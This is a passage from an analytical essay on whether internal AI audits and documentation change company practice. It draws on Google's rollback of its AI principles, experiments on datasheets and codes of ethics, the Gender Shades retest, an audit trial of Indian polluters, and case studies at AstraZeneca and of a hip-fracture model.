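Early changes usually take less work. In the photo-booth example, switching off the smile trigger by default takes one line in a design document, whereas changing it later means updating every booth. *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Selbst, 2021) adds that the earlier developers consider social values, the more likely the finished product is to reflect them, a point advocates of "values in design" have made for decades.

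However, the case for a change is also weakest before launch. No customer has complained, no journalist has asked about the system, and the auditors can only estimate how often it will fail, while the deadline is close and certain. A change that is easier to make is more likely to happen if other things are equal, but they rarely are before a launch.

### The company writes its own standard

All four premises assume a settled audit standard. Raji and colleagues suggest that, without a more formal standard, auditors can use the company's AI principles as a "North Star", but a company can change principles it wrote itself.

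Google, where most of the SMACTR team worked, did so in 2025. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the company had drawn up its principles in 2018 after an outcry over Project Maven, a US Department of Defense contract that it then chose not to renew. One section listed applications the company would not pursue, including weapons, surveillance that violated international norms, and any technology whose purpose contravened widely accepted principles of international law and human rights.

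On February 4, 2025, Google removed the section from its AI principles. Love, Solon and Alba (2025) confirmed the change using screenshots of the old page in *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles*. A spokesperson answered their questions with a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) noted that the change came weeks after Google's chief executive attended President Trump's inauguration.

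Google replaced the prohibitions with a promise of "appropriate human oversight, due diligence, and feedback mechanisms", according to SiliconANGLE's *Google quietly changes stance on using AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025). The new text still mentions international law and human rights, but says the company will try to align with them. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Google Joins Other Tech Giants In Retreating From Human Rights Commitments* (2025) called that reference "almost meaningless".

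In January 2025, an internal auditor at Google reviewing a proposal for software that helps aim a weapon could have recommended rejecting it at the scoping stage, citing the rule against such work. By March, the auditor could have asked only whether the team had arranged enough oversight and due diligence, and the audit itself would have counted towards the due diligence.

None of this shows that Google's internal audits failed, since an auditor has no power over what the company's leaders put in its principles. Because the principles were public, reporters could compare the two versions within a day. A company that keeps its audit standard private could make the same change without anyone outside noticing. Anthropic has also changed some of its commitments.

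### Why organisations keep procedures that change little

In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) argued that organisations adopt many formal structures because the society around them expects it. Following these expectations, which they call myths, brings an organisation legitimacy, resources and a better chance of survival, whether or not the structures help with the work. To keep its legitimacy, the organisation relaxes internal control and tolerates decoupling, a gap between formal procedure and daily work.

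On this account, a company might adopt SMACTR because clients and regulators expect some kind of audit. The auditors write honest reports, but the engineers build the product they were going to build anyway, and the company has little reason to make them act on the reports.

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) traced the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability, and argued that people expect more from audits than auditors can deliver. He also thought that audits impose their own values on an organisation, often with harmful side effects. For example, if auditors check the hiring model's shortlisting ratio every quarter, the engineers will learn to raise the ratio, even if the women they add are again too far down the list for recruiters to notice. Under decoupling, the audit would leave the model unchanged, but Power's argument implies that the engineers will change it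 to suit the auditors.

Power's later work is less pessimistic. *Modelling the microfoundations of the audit society* (Power, 2019) concludes that auditing does not inherently undermine an organisation's values and may strengthen them. *Twenty-five years of the audit society* (Power, 2024) uses the 2019 model to answer critics of the original book and suggests that researchers study the small processes inside organisations through which audits have their effects.

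The closest precedent for an audit of bias is probably US civil rights law. In *Working Law*, Edelman (2016) studied how employers responded to it. According to *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* (2019), she found that employers created practices that appeared to prohibit discrimination but did little to reduce it, and that these practices then influenced what judges accepted as compliance. Such practices are called symbolic compliance. Kimberly Krawiec, in a review of *Working Law*, highlights three factors that Edelman holds responsible: ambiguous law, no clear measure of outcomes, and intermediaries who interpret the law for the organisation.

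An internal AI audit can easily have all three features. The principle "Avoid unfair bias" is ambiguous, SMACTR sets no threshold for acceptable performance, and ethics staff, lawyers or consultants decide what the principle requires. The comparison also supports ORCAA's practice of setting the measure and the target in advance.

Selbst applies this way of thinking to laws that would require algorithmic impact assessments. The first goal of such a law is to make developers think about harm early enough to design a better system, and the second is to produce a record of their decisions for policymakers and the public. He expects the first goal to be met only in organisations that feel a social obligation and want to do more than comply. The second can justify the law whatever a company's motives are.

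This counts against expecting change from a voluntary, confidential audit. Without publication or a regulator, the audit leaves no public record and can serve only the goal that depends on the company's motives. Companies that volunteer may be better motivated than average, so their products might improve after an audit, but they might have improved without one too.

### Audit-washing

Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu warn in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (2022) that a weak audit can not only waste time but also give false assurance. The company gets credit for being responsible without doing the work, much as a polluter does through greenwashing. In *The necessity of AI audit standards boards*, Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2025) say that internal auditing "easily becomes safety-washing" and that current approaches to AI auditing can be actively harmful.

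An audit can do this kind of harm only if someone outside the company hears about it and becomes less careful. A regulator might inspect a different company instead, or a client might skip its own tests. An audit can be both too secret and too reassuring, because a company can announce that it was audited but withhold the findings. Critics accused HireVue of something close to this.

Manheim and colleagues do not think transparency alone would solve the problem. They prefer external audits if the standards are credible, and they don't trust the industry to write those standards. An earlier version of the paper, *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (2024), argues that AI auditors should copy both how fields such as aviation, nuclear energy and financial accounting conduct audits and how they govern the setting of audit standards. Under that arrangement, a company could not remove an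 inconvenient rule on its own.

Audit-washing is hard to prove because a critic needs evidence both that the audit was weak and that it displaced something better. If nobody would have inspected the hiring model otherwise, a weak audit may still be better than none.

### What documents might do anyway

Defenders of internal audits can accept much of this and still expect some benefit. Winecoff and Bogen, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a policy organisation in Washington, reviewed 37 proposed frameworks for documenting AI and 22 papers with evidence about their use. They identified four ways in which documentation is supposed to improve governance, along with four kinds of obstacle. The obstacles match the benefits fairly well, as the hiring company can illustrate:

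- **Informing people about risks and proper uses.** The sales staff read that the model is unfit for senior posts and stop selling it for them. But engineers with little time or reward for writing may have left that line out.
- **Helping teams work together.** The data and product teams discover that they mean different things by "good candidate". This requires them to read each other's documents, and large organisations often communicate badly.
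- **Prompting ethical deliberation.** An engineer who is describing the old hiring records notices that they reflect past bias. The engineer may still be afraid to raise it, or have no authority to replace the data.
- **Supporting good development practice.** A template asks for results by sex and race, so the team runs tests it would have skipped. If the template fits badly with daily work, someone fills it in the night before launch.

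Winecoff and Bogen conclude that the obstacles often prevent the benefits. Their evidence also shows how little testing there has been, since only eight of the 37 frameworks came with empirical evidence about implementation. The other 14 empirical papers came from further searches and experts' suggestions. Because Winecoff and Bogen chose publications for relevance rather than by a fixed rule, their review is a good guide to what can go wrong but can't be used to estimate how often it does.

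Raji and colleagues hold that an audit should at least make participants reflect, which trains them in ethical awareness. Reflection is also the benefit most easily undermined when engineers lack the power to act on it.

Records may lead to change even if the company lacks goodwill when it makes them. Winecoff and Bogen note that nobody can work out from a finished system which reviews took place or why the team made its choices, and that these facts are very hard to reconstruct later. Notes written during development could therefore help a court, a regulator or a new chief executive years afterwards, provided the company has kept them and someone has the power to demand them. Managers who expect such a demand may also behave better from the start, as in the lawsuit calculation.

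A third reply is that even a symbolic commitment gives employees something to cite. A manager can easily overrule an engineer who objects to a product on personal grounds, but if the engineer quotes the company's published principles, the manager has to explain why they don't apply. *Structure, Agency, and Working Law* leaves open when symbolic structures might become effective, and committed staff with a clear text to quote are a plausible part of the answer.

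Google's history gives this reply some support, though less than it first appears to. Public and internal pressure over Project Maven led to the 2018 principles, rather than resulting from them. For almost seven years afterwards, employees could quote a rule against weapons. After Google removed the rule, they could still object, but they could no longer cite a current company promise.

### Observations that would favour each side

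Both sides expect an audited company to have plenty of documents, so counting documents can't settle the argument. They disagree about what happens next.

| Where to look | If the procedure produces change | If it is mostly symbolic |
|---|---|---|
| Similar products with and without an audit | Audited products change more, in ways that match the findings | Both change about equally |
| Expensive recommendations | Managers sometimes delay or cancel a launch | Teams make the cheap fixes and defer the rest |
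| Harms the auditors did not measure | These fall too | Only the audited number improves |
| Choice of products to audit | The riskiest products get the fullest audits | Audits cluster on products nobody worries about |
| A principle that blocks a profitable product | The company drops the product | The company rewrites the principle |

A cancelled launch is strong evidence that an audit changed practice if the product was profitable and the managers' reasons match the auditors' report. If the product was already failing, the evidence is weak because managers might have cancelled it without the audit.

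The number of problems that auditors report can fall for several reasons. Suppose they find serious faults in 30 of a company's 100 products in the first year and in only 5 of 100 in the fourth. The engineers may have learned to prevent faults or to hide them, or the auditors may have learned to leave out findings that annoy their managers. Someone with no stake in the result would have to retest the products to find out.

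## Studies with a comparison group

To find out whether audits improve its AI systems, a company could audit a randomly chosen half of its new products and ask outsiders to test all of them a year later. Random selection matters because careful teams would otherwise be the most likely to volunteer.

The experiments on AI and software are small. Researchers give one document or tool to some engineers, withhold it from others, and watch both groups work for about an hour. These experiments test parts of an internal audit, such as a datasheet or a code of ethics, rather than a whole one. Two larger studies followed companies for months or years, but one was about an external audit of face-analysis software and the other was about pollution.

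### Does a datasheet help engineers notice a problem?

*Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics* (Boyd, 2020) describes a July 2020 experiment with 23 people who work with machine learning, eight of them students. Each participant received a request from an imaginary chain of jewellery shops for software to find faces in its security footage, recognise repeat offenders and spot suspicious behaviour. They also received 171 photographs as sample training data, which Boyd had picked so that about 71% appeared to show men and 89% white people. Eleven participants, chosen at random, also got a datasheet. Everyone worked for about 25 minutes while thinking aloud, then answered interview questions that moved gradually towards ethics.

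Seven of the 11 people with a datasheet raised an ethical problem before the interview, compared with four of the 12 without one. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because if datasheets had no effect, random assignment alone would produce a gap this large, in either direction, about once in five experiments.

The recordings are stronger evidence than the totals that the datasheet was the cause. Four of the seven raised their first problem while reading it. One engineer had been joking about which parts to ignore, then reached an answer stating that nobody had analysed the effects on the people in the photographs, and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable."

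Ten of the 11 read at least some of the datasheet without encouragement, which surprised Boyd. Three complained about its length and closed it, but returned to it when they had questions about the data. The one person who never read it was the only participant who named no ethical problem, even when asked directly.

However, Boyd wrote this datasheet for the experiment, and its section on ethical considerations told readers that the photographs came from a source whose users were mostly white men. Some participants may simply have repeated what they had read. People who write real datasheets may not notice such a problem, or may get it wrong, as the SMACTR team did with skin type.

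The people without a datasheet may also have noticed more than they said. All eight who had raised nothing during the task named a problem in the interview, three of them before the direct question about ethics. Boyd suggests that they might have thought ethical problems were irrelevant to the task, and that asking engineers about ethics could help a lot. This supports the interviews in SMACTR's mapping stage at least as much as it supports datasheets. Boyd would ask only occasionally, because engineers who hear the same question at every meeting may start answering "no" out of habit.

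Participants who noticed the skewed photographs disagreed on a remedy. Some wanted the faces to match the shops' customers, others wanted equal numbers from each group, and one wanted them to match the criminal population. One participant, who had no datasheet, planned to automatically darken existing photographs of light-skinned people. Four participants, all with datasheets, suggested replacing the dataset, but most of these ideas came up in the interview, after Boyd had asked about the data's limits.

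Of the five steps from a document to less harm, this experiment mostly covers the reading. The readers had no manager, client or deadline, and no authority to change a real product. One participant said it's "important to be able to raise your voice without losing your job," and an engineer at a real company who noticed just as much might say less.

### Tools and formats

Datasheets and model cards are less useful when engineers leave the difficult sections blank. To discourage this, Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023) built DocML, a tool described in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*. It shows the sections of a model card next to the code, explains what belongs in each, and warns users about empty sections before they export the card.

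All 16 participants had built and shared models before, and the researchers randomly gave DocML to eight of them. Everyone learned about model cards, then spent about 20 minutes on each of two tasks. They chose between two models and completed a poor model card in the first task, then built a new model and updated the card in the second.

Three of the eight people with DocML wrote something about ethics, such as a note that the model used race and ethnicity, compared with none of the eight without it. A gap this large would again occur by chance about one time in five. According to a footnote, a technical fault also kept one of those three people from using DocML until the end of the second task, so the tool may account for only two of the three entries.

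Bhat and colleagues also planted three contradictions between the model card and the code, without telling the participants. Each group of eight people therefore had 24 chances to fix one. The group without DocML fixed ten and the group with it fixed nine. DocML seems to have broadened what people wrote about without making it more accurate. An auditor who only checks that each section of a card contains some text would still prefer the DocML group's cards.

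The experiment may understate what DocML can do. The participants who used DocML were still learning it, and the control group had just been told about model cards, which also reminded them to write the cards well. The researchers say a lab study like this cannot properly test whether reminders work in daily life.

Even so, the experiment covers only the first step, producing the document. A record that a model uses race helps whoever later decides whether it should, but nobody in the experiment had to make that decision.

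In a newer experiment, Bogucka, Constantinides and colleagues (2025) studied how readers use documentation. *Impact Assessment Card* describes a short card that sets out an AI system's purpose, risks, benefits and safeguards in plain terms. The researchers recruited 235 participants from among AI developers, compliance experts and the US public. Each participant used either the card or a full impact assessment report to write an email for or against a proposed system. The researchers chose this task because compliance experts write similar emails to ethics committees.

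People with the card finished faster and wrote better emails in all three groups. The study had 235 participants, many more than the other two, but no group went without a document. It can therefore show that a short format works better than a long one, but not that either is better than no document. No committee acted on the emails, so the study didn't test whether the format affects decisions.

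Bogucka and colleagues cite an earlier study in which non-experts found a short model card easier to understand than a long one, but trusted the AI slightly less after reading it. The lower trust may be a drawback, though it might be a good thing if the AI deserves less trust. For an internal audit, the lesson is to put the finding that should delay a launch in the short summary report, because a busy head of product is unlikely to look for it in the design history file.

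### Do written principles change decisions?

Companies would have less need for audits if their AI principles alone changed engineers' decisions. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether a professional body's code has a similar effect, using that of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM).

In one study, 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers imagined that they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture rested on strong ethical standards. The others read that it rested on the ACM code of ethics, and saw a short version with a link to the full text. Everyone then faced 11 dilemmas, most based on questions that real developers had posted online, and picked one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

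The researchers found no statistically significant difference on any dilemma between participants who saw the code of ethics and those who did not, among either students or professionals. One dilemma resembled a dispute in which an engineer took self-driving car code home from Waymo before joining Uber. In both groups of professionals, 84% chose to stay late at the office instead of downloading company data to a personal drive. Another resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which cars ran cleanly only when their software detected an emissions test. The published counts imply that 21 of the 49 professionals who saw the code of ethics were willing to write software of that kind, as were 21 of the 56 who did not see it.

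Codes could still have an effect that this experiment was too small to detect. If the code had moved 15 in every 100 professionals to a different answer on one dilemma, an experiment of this size would have missed the change more often than it found it. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose a particular option, compared with 50% of the others, but the difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. They made 22 (11 dilemmas for each of two groups), and about one of those would normally look significant by chance.

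The control group had also read about "strong ethical standards", so the experiment compares a detailed code with a vague promise, not with no mention of ethics. Participants also only said what they would do, with nothing at stake. McNamara and colleagues cite six earlier studies in other fields that found fewer unethical decisions when people had a code, and two that found no effect, so their result does not settle whether codes affect decisions.

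The result fits Raji and colleagues' view that principles need a procedure, so it is less discouraging for internal audits than it may appear. However, it provides no evidence that adding an auditor would have a larger effect.

None of the 19 students who mentioned the Volkswagen scandal afterwards would have written the cheating software, while about 12 of the other 44 would have. Students were not randomly assigned to know about the scandal, and those who follow the news may differ in other ways. But a concrete failure may influence engineers more than a general rule does. SMACTR's auditors already look for past problems with similar products during scoping, so they could easily tell the engineers what they find.

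### Companies that auditors named in public

The best-known evidence that an audit can change a commercial AI system comes from audits by outside researchers. In May 2017, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested how software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii (maker of Face++) classified faces as male or female. They published the results in 2018 as *Gender Shades*. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 with the same photographs of members of parliament, and also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

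| Company | Named in first audit | Overall error, 2017 | Overall error, 2018 | Gap between best and worst groups, 2017 | Gap, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 6.2% | 0.5% | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | Yes | 9.9% | 1.6% | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | Yes | 12.1% | 4.4% | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 6.6% | Not tested | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 8.7% | Not tested | 31.4 points |

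In 2018, every company's software made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women, but the three named companies had reduced their error rates for that group by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Their systems had changed, which is further along the five steps than any of the lab experiments reach.

The audit's effect is harder to determine because nobody had tested the software of the comparison companies, Amazon and Kairos, in 2017. If Amazon's overall error rate was 17% then, Amazon improved as much as Face++ without being named in the audit, but if the rate was 9%, it barely changed. Raji and Buolamwini accept that they cannot tell how fast the unnamed companies were improving.

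The named companies may also have been planning better versions already. The auditors sent them the paper, without company names, on December 19, 2017, and the *New York Times* reported the results on February 9, 2018. IBM released a new version in 66 days, which is little time to gather data, retrain a model and test it, so some of that work may have started before the auditors wrote. Microsoft and Face++ each took about 190 days, which left more time to do the work in response to the audit.

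IBM and Microsoft both mentioned *Gender Shades* when they announced their updates, and accuracy improved most for darker-skinned women, the group the audit had highlighted. This is some evidence that the audit led to the improvements, but a general upgrade would also have helped this group most, because the software made most of its mistakes on them. It made almost no mistakes on lighter-skinned men in 2017, so there was little left to improve.

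Publicity is another explanation, and it matters more for internal audits. The companies knew that the press and their customers would soon learn about the fault and see how they compared with their rivals. An internal auditor can give managers the same finding without that pressure. To separate the effect of the finding from the effect of publicity, researchers would need to randomly assign companies to have their faults reported privately or publicly. The existing study shows that companies can make large improvements within seven months when they want to, but not that a confidential report would motivate them to do so.

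A company that tests its own fix can report a much lower error rate than outside auditors find. IBM built its own version of the test and reported an error rate of 3.46% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini measured 16.97%. IBM had counted only results with a confidence score of at least 99%, whereas the auditors counted the highest-scoring result for every face the software detected. Both figures can be correct, but a manager who saw only IBM's would think the problem was almost solved.

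Better results on one task may also leave the wider problem unsolved. In 2019, the US standards agency NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on a different task, checking whether two photographs show the same person. Depending on the algorithm, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. The 2018 retest did not measure whether anyone suffered less harm.

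In June 2020, after widespread protests for racial equality in the United States, IBM stopped selling face-recognition software altogether. Amazon announced a pause of at least a year in police use of its product, and Microsoft said it would not sell to the police until there was a federal law. These decisions may have reduced harm more than the lower error rates did, but they followed two years of campaigning and public protest, so the audit deserves only a small part of the credit.

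### Changing who picks and pays the auditor

The strongest experiment studied pollution audits rather than AI. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the pollution regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential for pollution had been required to hire an auditor to measure their emissions in three seasons of the year and send a report to the regulator.

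The system's rules included most of the features that are supposed to make an audit credible. Auditors followed a standard format, needed technical qualifications, and had to renew their certificates every two years. They could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their licence for a false report. But some auditors charged less than it would have cost to take the measurements, which suggests that they made up some of the readings.

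The researchers randomly assigned about half of the 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions to a reformed system for 2009 and 2010.

| | Ordinary audit | Reformed audit |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the auditor | The plant | A lottery run by the researchers |
| Who pays | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees on average |
| Who checks the readings | Usually nobody | Engineering colleges, which repeat a random 20% of them without warning |
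| Reward for accuracy | None | From the second year, 52,500 rupees for the most accurate half of auditors and 35,000 for the least accurate quarter |

To check the ordinary audits, the researchers had the same colleges measure emissions at some of those plants too. They found that 29% of the audit readings falsely showed a plant meeting the legal limit. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, where they were less likely to attract attention than much lower readings.

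Under the reformed system, auditors were 80% less likely to report a plant falsely as compliant, which lowers the rate of false reports from 29% to about 6%. Several audit firms worked in both systems at once, and the result held when the researchers compared each firm's reports across the two. Because the same firms reported more honestly when they had an incentive to, it is hard to blame the false reports on a few bad firms or a lack of skill.

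About six months after the last audits, an independent survey found that average pollution at the plants with reformed audits was lower by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of this modest drop came from the dirtiest plants. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for plants far above the limit, so those plants had the most to lose from an accurate report.

Of these studies, the one by Duflo and colleagues comes closest to the last of the five steps. They measured the pollution that damages health, though not health itself. Every plant in the reformed group got the whole package, so they cannot say which part of the reform mattered most. Weaker, non-experimental evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus helped on its own.

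The regulator later adopted part of the reform. According to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, new guidelines in 2015 required auditors to be assigned at random.

The trial shows that two audits requiring the same measurements can produce very different reports, depending on who employs the auditor and whether anyone checks the work. This undermines the argument that a fixed procedure makes findings credible. The ordinary auditors in Gujarat had a fixed procedure, and many used it to produce false reports that looked correct. The regulator distrusted those reports so much that it barely reviewed them. Because both groups of plants had audits, the trial cannot show that an audit is better than none.

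An AI company could copy some of the reform cheaply. It could assign internal auditors to products at random, so that product managers can't pick lenient ones, and have a second team recheck some of the audits. A company that runs 50 audits a year would match Gujarat's rate by rechecking ten. It could also pay auditors from a budget that product managers don't control, and base their bonuses on accuracy instead of launches.

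The threat of penalties behind the Gujarat audits would be harder to copy, because managers who ignore an internal AI audit may face none. Gujarat's regulator could fine a plant, close it, or cut off its water and electricity, and the researchers think plants reduced their pollution because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

Pollution is also easier to recheck than most of what an AI auditor assesses. A second team can take another water sample at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit. It could just as easily recalculate the hiring model's ratio of 0.65. But if the first auditor rated the harm to people with career gaps as "mid", the second team could not measure that harm and would have to make its own judgment.

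## Audits observed or carried out from inside an organisation

Few companies have let anyone publish a detailed inside account of an AI audit. Raji and colleagues demonstrated SMACTR on an invented consultancy, and published examples of a real company applying the five stages to its own product are hard to find, though companies may have run such audits and kept them private. In *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2022), Mökander and Floridi could name only three earlier case studies of auditing AI against ethical principles, including Buolamwini and Gebru's face-analysis study.

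Three published cases come close to the internal audits that Raji and colleagues proposed. The drug company AstraZeneca let researchers observe it for a year as it prepared for and underwent an AI audit. A medical team used an adapted version of SMACTR to audit a model that detects hip fractures. The hiring-software company pymetrics opened its code to academics, who roughly followed SMACTR's stages. The auditors in all three cases had access that outsiders usually lack, although none of the audits was done entirely by a company's own auditors.

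### AstraZeneca's audit

AstraZeneca, which then had more than 76,000 employees, uses AI to search for new drugs, analyse medical images and sort reports of side effects. In November 2020 it published five principles: its use of data and AI should be private and secure, explainable and transparent, fair, accountable, and human-centric and socially beneficial. It then wrote a compliance document that turned each principle into more specific commitments. It also produced an online playbook for developers, created a board to review high-risk uses, and set up an internal advice service. Each business area could design its own procedures as long as they fitted the principles.

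AstraZeneca's audit took place in the last quarter of 2021. The company's internal audit function, the standing department that checks controls across the company, coordinated it and hired a large professional services firm to carry it out. It was therefore a commissioned external audit, although the results were for AstraZeneca's own decision-makers.

The audit had two parts. In the governance review, the auditors asked whether the company's structures and processes for AI were sound and complete. In the project reviews, they looked more closely at selected teams that built or used AI, to see whether those teams followed the processes. For both parts, they interviewed staff and read samples of documents. They did not test any model or examine any code, datasets or outputs. This surprised some interviewees, including one employee who told the researchers, "I don't see what this has to do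 with AI?"

The auditors preferred open questions to a checklist, asking, for example, what evidence would show that a particular system was fair. Mökander and Floridi thought the audit was most useful when the auditors and AstraZeneca's experts argued about how to measure such things.

Even this fairly light audit took 14 weeks and about 2,000 person-hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee. About four more people had coordinated AI governance full time during 2020 and 2021.

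Mökander and Floridi followed the process for 12 months. They joined weekly meetings, read working documents, sat in while the auditors questioned staff, and interviewed 18 people for an hour or two each. AstraZeneca funded Mökander's doctoral studentship at Oxford, and the researchers acknowledge that such funding can create pressure to report good news. It is somewhat reassuring that several of their findings are unflattering to the company, but they still depended on it for access.

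### Which systems count as AI?

AstraZeneca's staff disagreed about what the audit should cover. Internal auditors worried that a narrow definition of AI would let risks go unnoticed. Some managers and statisticians replied that a broad one would add paperwork to methods they had used safely for years. One manager said, "We are not doing any AI projects", and described the work as only large-scale analysis with standard statistics.

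The company used examples instead of a definition to settle which systems its rules cover. The rules cover an automated statistical test that helps to sort patients into different arms of a clinical trial, because the result affects what happens to a patient. They do not cover a t-test, a standard check of whether two averages differ by more than chance, when a researcher runs it during data analysis, even though the mathematics may be identical. Systems covered by the rules are then rated low, medium or high risk, based on the harm they could do and how much they decide without a human.

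This was a practical answer, but it did not give the company a list of its AI systems, so the auditors had to rely on the business areas to identify and choose the projects for review. Suppose a business area has 40 AI systems and its manager offers the three with the best paperwork. The auditors can truthfully report that all three teams followed the process and still know almost nothing about the other 37. AstraZeneca's auditors could not have drawn projects at random, because they had no equivalent of the list of plants that let researchers in the Gujarat pollution trial assign auditors by lottery.

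The word "risk" caused a similar problem. Employees in research and development, many of whom handle patient data, tended to think of harm to patients, while those in the commercial business thought of money and contracts. Two teams could therefore rate similar systems differently and both believe they had applied the same rule.

Systems from outside suppliers were even harder to audit. AstraZeneca's compliance document calls for robust and inclusive datasets, so the auditors asked how each team had collected and cleaned its data. Someone could answer for systems built in-house, but neither the staff nor the auditors could fully see what data suppliers had used for purchased systems. One employee had asked an outside partner for the data and failed to get it.

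Mökander and Floridi warn that if a company audits only the systems it builds, its teams have a reason to buy their riskiest systems instead of building them. They recommend applying the same requirements to purchased systems, and adding ethical criteria to the checks the company already makes when it buys software.

### What changed, and what nobody measured

The clearest changes at AstraZeneca came before the auditors had reported anything. Because managers knew an audit was coming, they talked to their teams about the principles, and business areas developed procedures so they could show they were complying. These are changes in working processes, the fourth of the five steps by which a document can lead to less harm, and they did not depend on anyone reading a report. Several interviewees worried that their colleagues cared too much about the audit itself, and one felt the need to remind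 the team that the aim was "to do the right thing".

AstraZeneca had spent over six months writing the principles and about another year spreading them, but parts of the company still did not know about the compliance document when the audit took place.

It is also hard to say how much of the change the audit caused. AstraZeneca had already asked its business areas to create their own procedures, so some would have done this without the audit, perhaps more slowly. The researchers had no similar, unaudited company to compare it with. One employee praised the company's AI ethics team for raising new points about a project, but this was advice from colleagues during development and might have come without an audit.

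Mökander and Floridi chose to describe only the difficulties of carrying out such an audit, partly because the ethical risks of a particular system are hard to assess. They did not try to measure any effect on AI systems, so the study contains no evidence on whether the new procedures made AstraZeneca's models safer or fairer.

### Adapting SMACTR for hospitals

Liu and colleagues kept SMACTR's five stages but divided the work between developers, who can change a model, and users such as hospitals, who usually can't. Their audit also starts with a narrower focus on what the system is for and what should improve if it works. Auditors do not need to debate which values apply, because medicine already has an agreed aim of improving patients' health fairly.

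The hip-fracture model was intended to detect fractures near the top of the thigh bone on emergency department X-rays. Staff would then admit the patient to an orthopaedic team and order more imaging if necessary. The intended benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Liu and colleagues also want auditors to name any outcome so severe that it should never happen, comparable to a surgeon operating on the wrong limb.

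The mapping stage covers the patient's whole route through the hospital as well as the software. In the hip-fracture audit, the team listed possible failures and scored each from 1 to 4 for severity and for occurrence. The top severity score meant possible injury or death, and the top occurrence score meant several times a day. The lowest occurrence score meant at most once in six months. The team left out the detection score used in classic FMEA because hospital staff could not easily have noticed most of the failures, and multiplying by a score that is the same for every failure doesn't change the ranking. Liu and colleagues warn against treating these scores as a measure of safety or setting a pass mark for them.

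Their testing stage has three parts:

- **Exploratory error analysis.** The auditors look at the model's mistakes one by one to find out what they have in common.
- **Subgroup testing.** They compare results for different kinds of patient, but treat any gap as a lead to follow up, because the groups are often small.
- **Adversarial testing.** They try to make the model fail.

Liu and colleagues also count a correct answer as an error if the model clearly reached it for a bad reason. For instance, a skin-cancer model might rely on the marks that surgeons draw around suspicious moles, and then fail on an unmarked mole.

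Their advice on access could help with AstraZeneca's supplier problem. They consider the complete training data a low priority, because a model can make almost no errors on its training data and still do badly in a hospital. They would settle for a datasheet and a way to run new cases through the model, which they think provides most of the benefit of seeing its code. An auditor who can't get a supplier's data could still test the model on the company's own cases, if the contract allows it.

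### The hip-fracture detector

An accurate hip fracture detector would be useful. According to HealthITAnalytics' *AI to Detect Hip Fracture Outperforms Clinicians, But Use May Be Limited*, up to 10% of patients with a suspected hip fracture get no diagnosis from their first X-ray and need further imaging.

Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues (2022), in *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system*, tested a fracture-detection model trained on X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. They first compared it with five radiologists on 200 X-rays with a fracture and 200 without. The model's area under the curve (AUC) was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969, according to Health Imaging's *Researchers cite safety concerns after uncovering 'harmful behavior' of fracture-detecting AI model*. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with a fracture gets a higher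 score than a randomly chosen one without. The 400 X-rays form 40,000 such pairs, so the model misordered the equivalent of about 240 pairs and the radiologists about 1,240.

The researchers then tested the model on X-rays from Stanford University's hospital in California and audited its mistakes. They found several reasons for caution, though a hospital that saw only the earlier figures might have started using the model at once.

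At Stanford, the model still separated fractures from healthy hips well, but its operating point (the balance between missed fractures and false alarms at a given cut-off score) had shifted. Suppose a cut-off of 0.5 catches 95 of every 100 fractures in Adelaide. If another hospital's X-ray machines produce slightly different images, every score might be lower. The same cut-off might then catch only 80 in 100, even if the model still ranked the X-rays in almost the same order and its AUC hardly changed.

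The model also made more mistakes on patients with abnormal bones, such as those with Paget's disease, which makes bones grow misshapen. And it missed a fracture that Liu and colleagues describe as extremely obvious. Radiologists mostly make a different sort of mistake, such as overlooking something subtle. A doctor who assumes that the software can handle the easy cases might therefore check those least carefully, even though it can miss obvious fractures.

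Liu and colleagues list possible responses to such findings. Developers can retrain the model, move the cut-off, or change how the model is meant to be used. Hospitals can add human checks, restrict the model to some patients, or stop using it. For this detector, it would be sensible for each hospital to set the cut-off using its own X-rays and have a radiologist read every X-ray that shows abnormal bone.

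The study is good evidence that an audit can reveal dangers that an excellent accuracy score misses. It is weaker evidence that hospitals could do the same, because Lauren Oakden-Rayner helped to write both the framework and the study, and few hospitals have anyone with her experience. The evaluation also took place before clinical use, so it can't show whether an audit changes a hospital's decisions or its patients' outcomes.

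### Outside researchers with inside access

People applying for jobs at pymetrics' clients play 12 short online games meant to measure traits such as attention and willingness to take risks. For each job, the client picks 50 to 100 of its best current employees to play the same games. A model learns how these employees' play differs from other people's, then recommends the applicants who play most like the employees.

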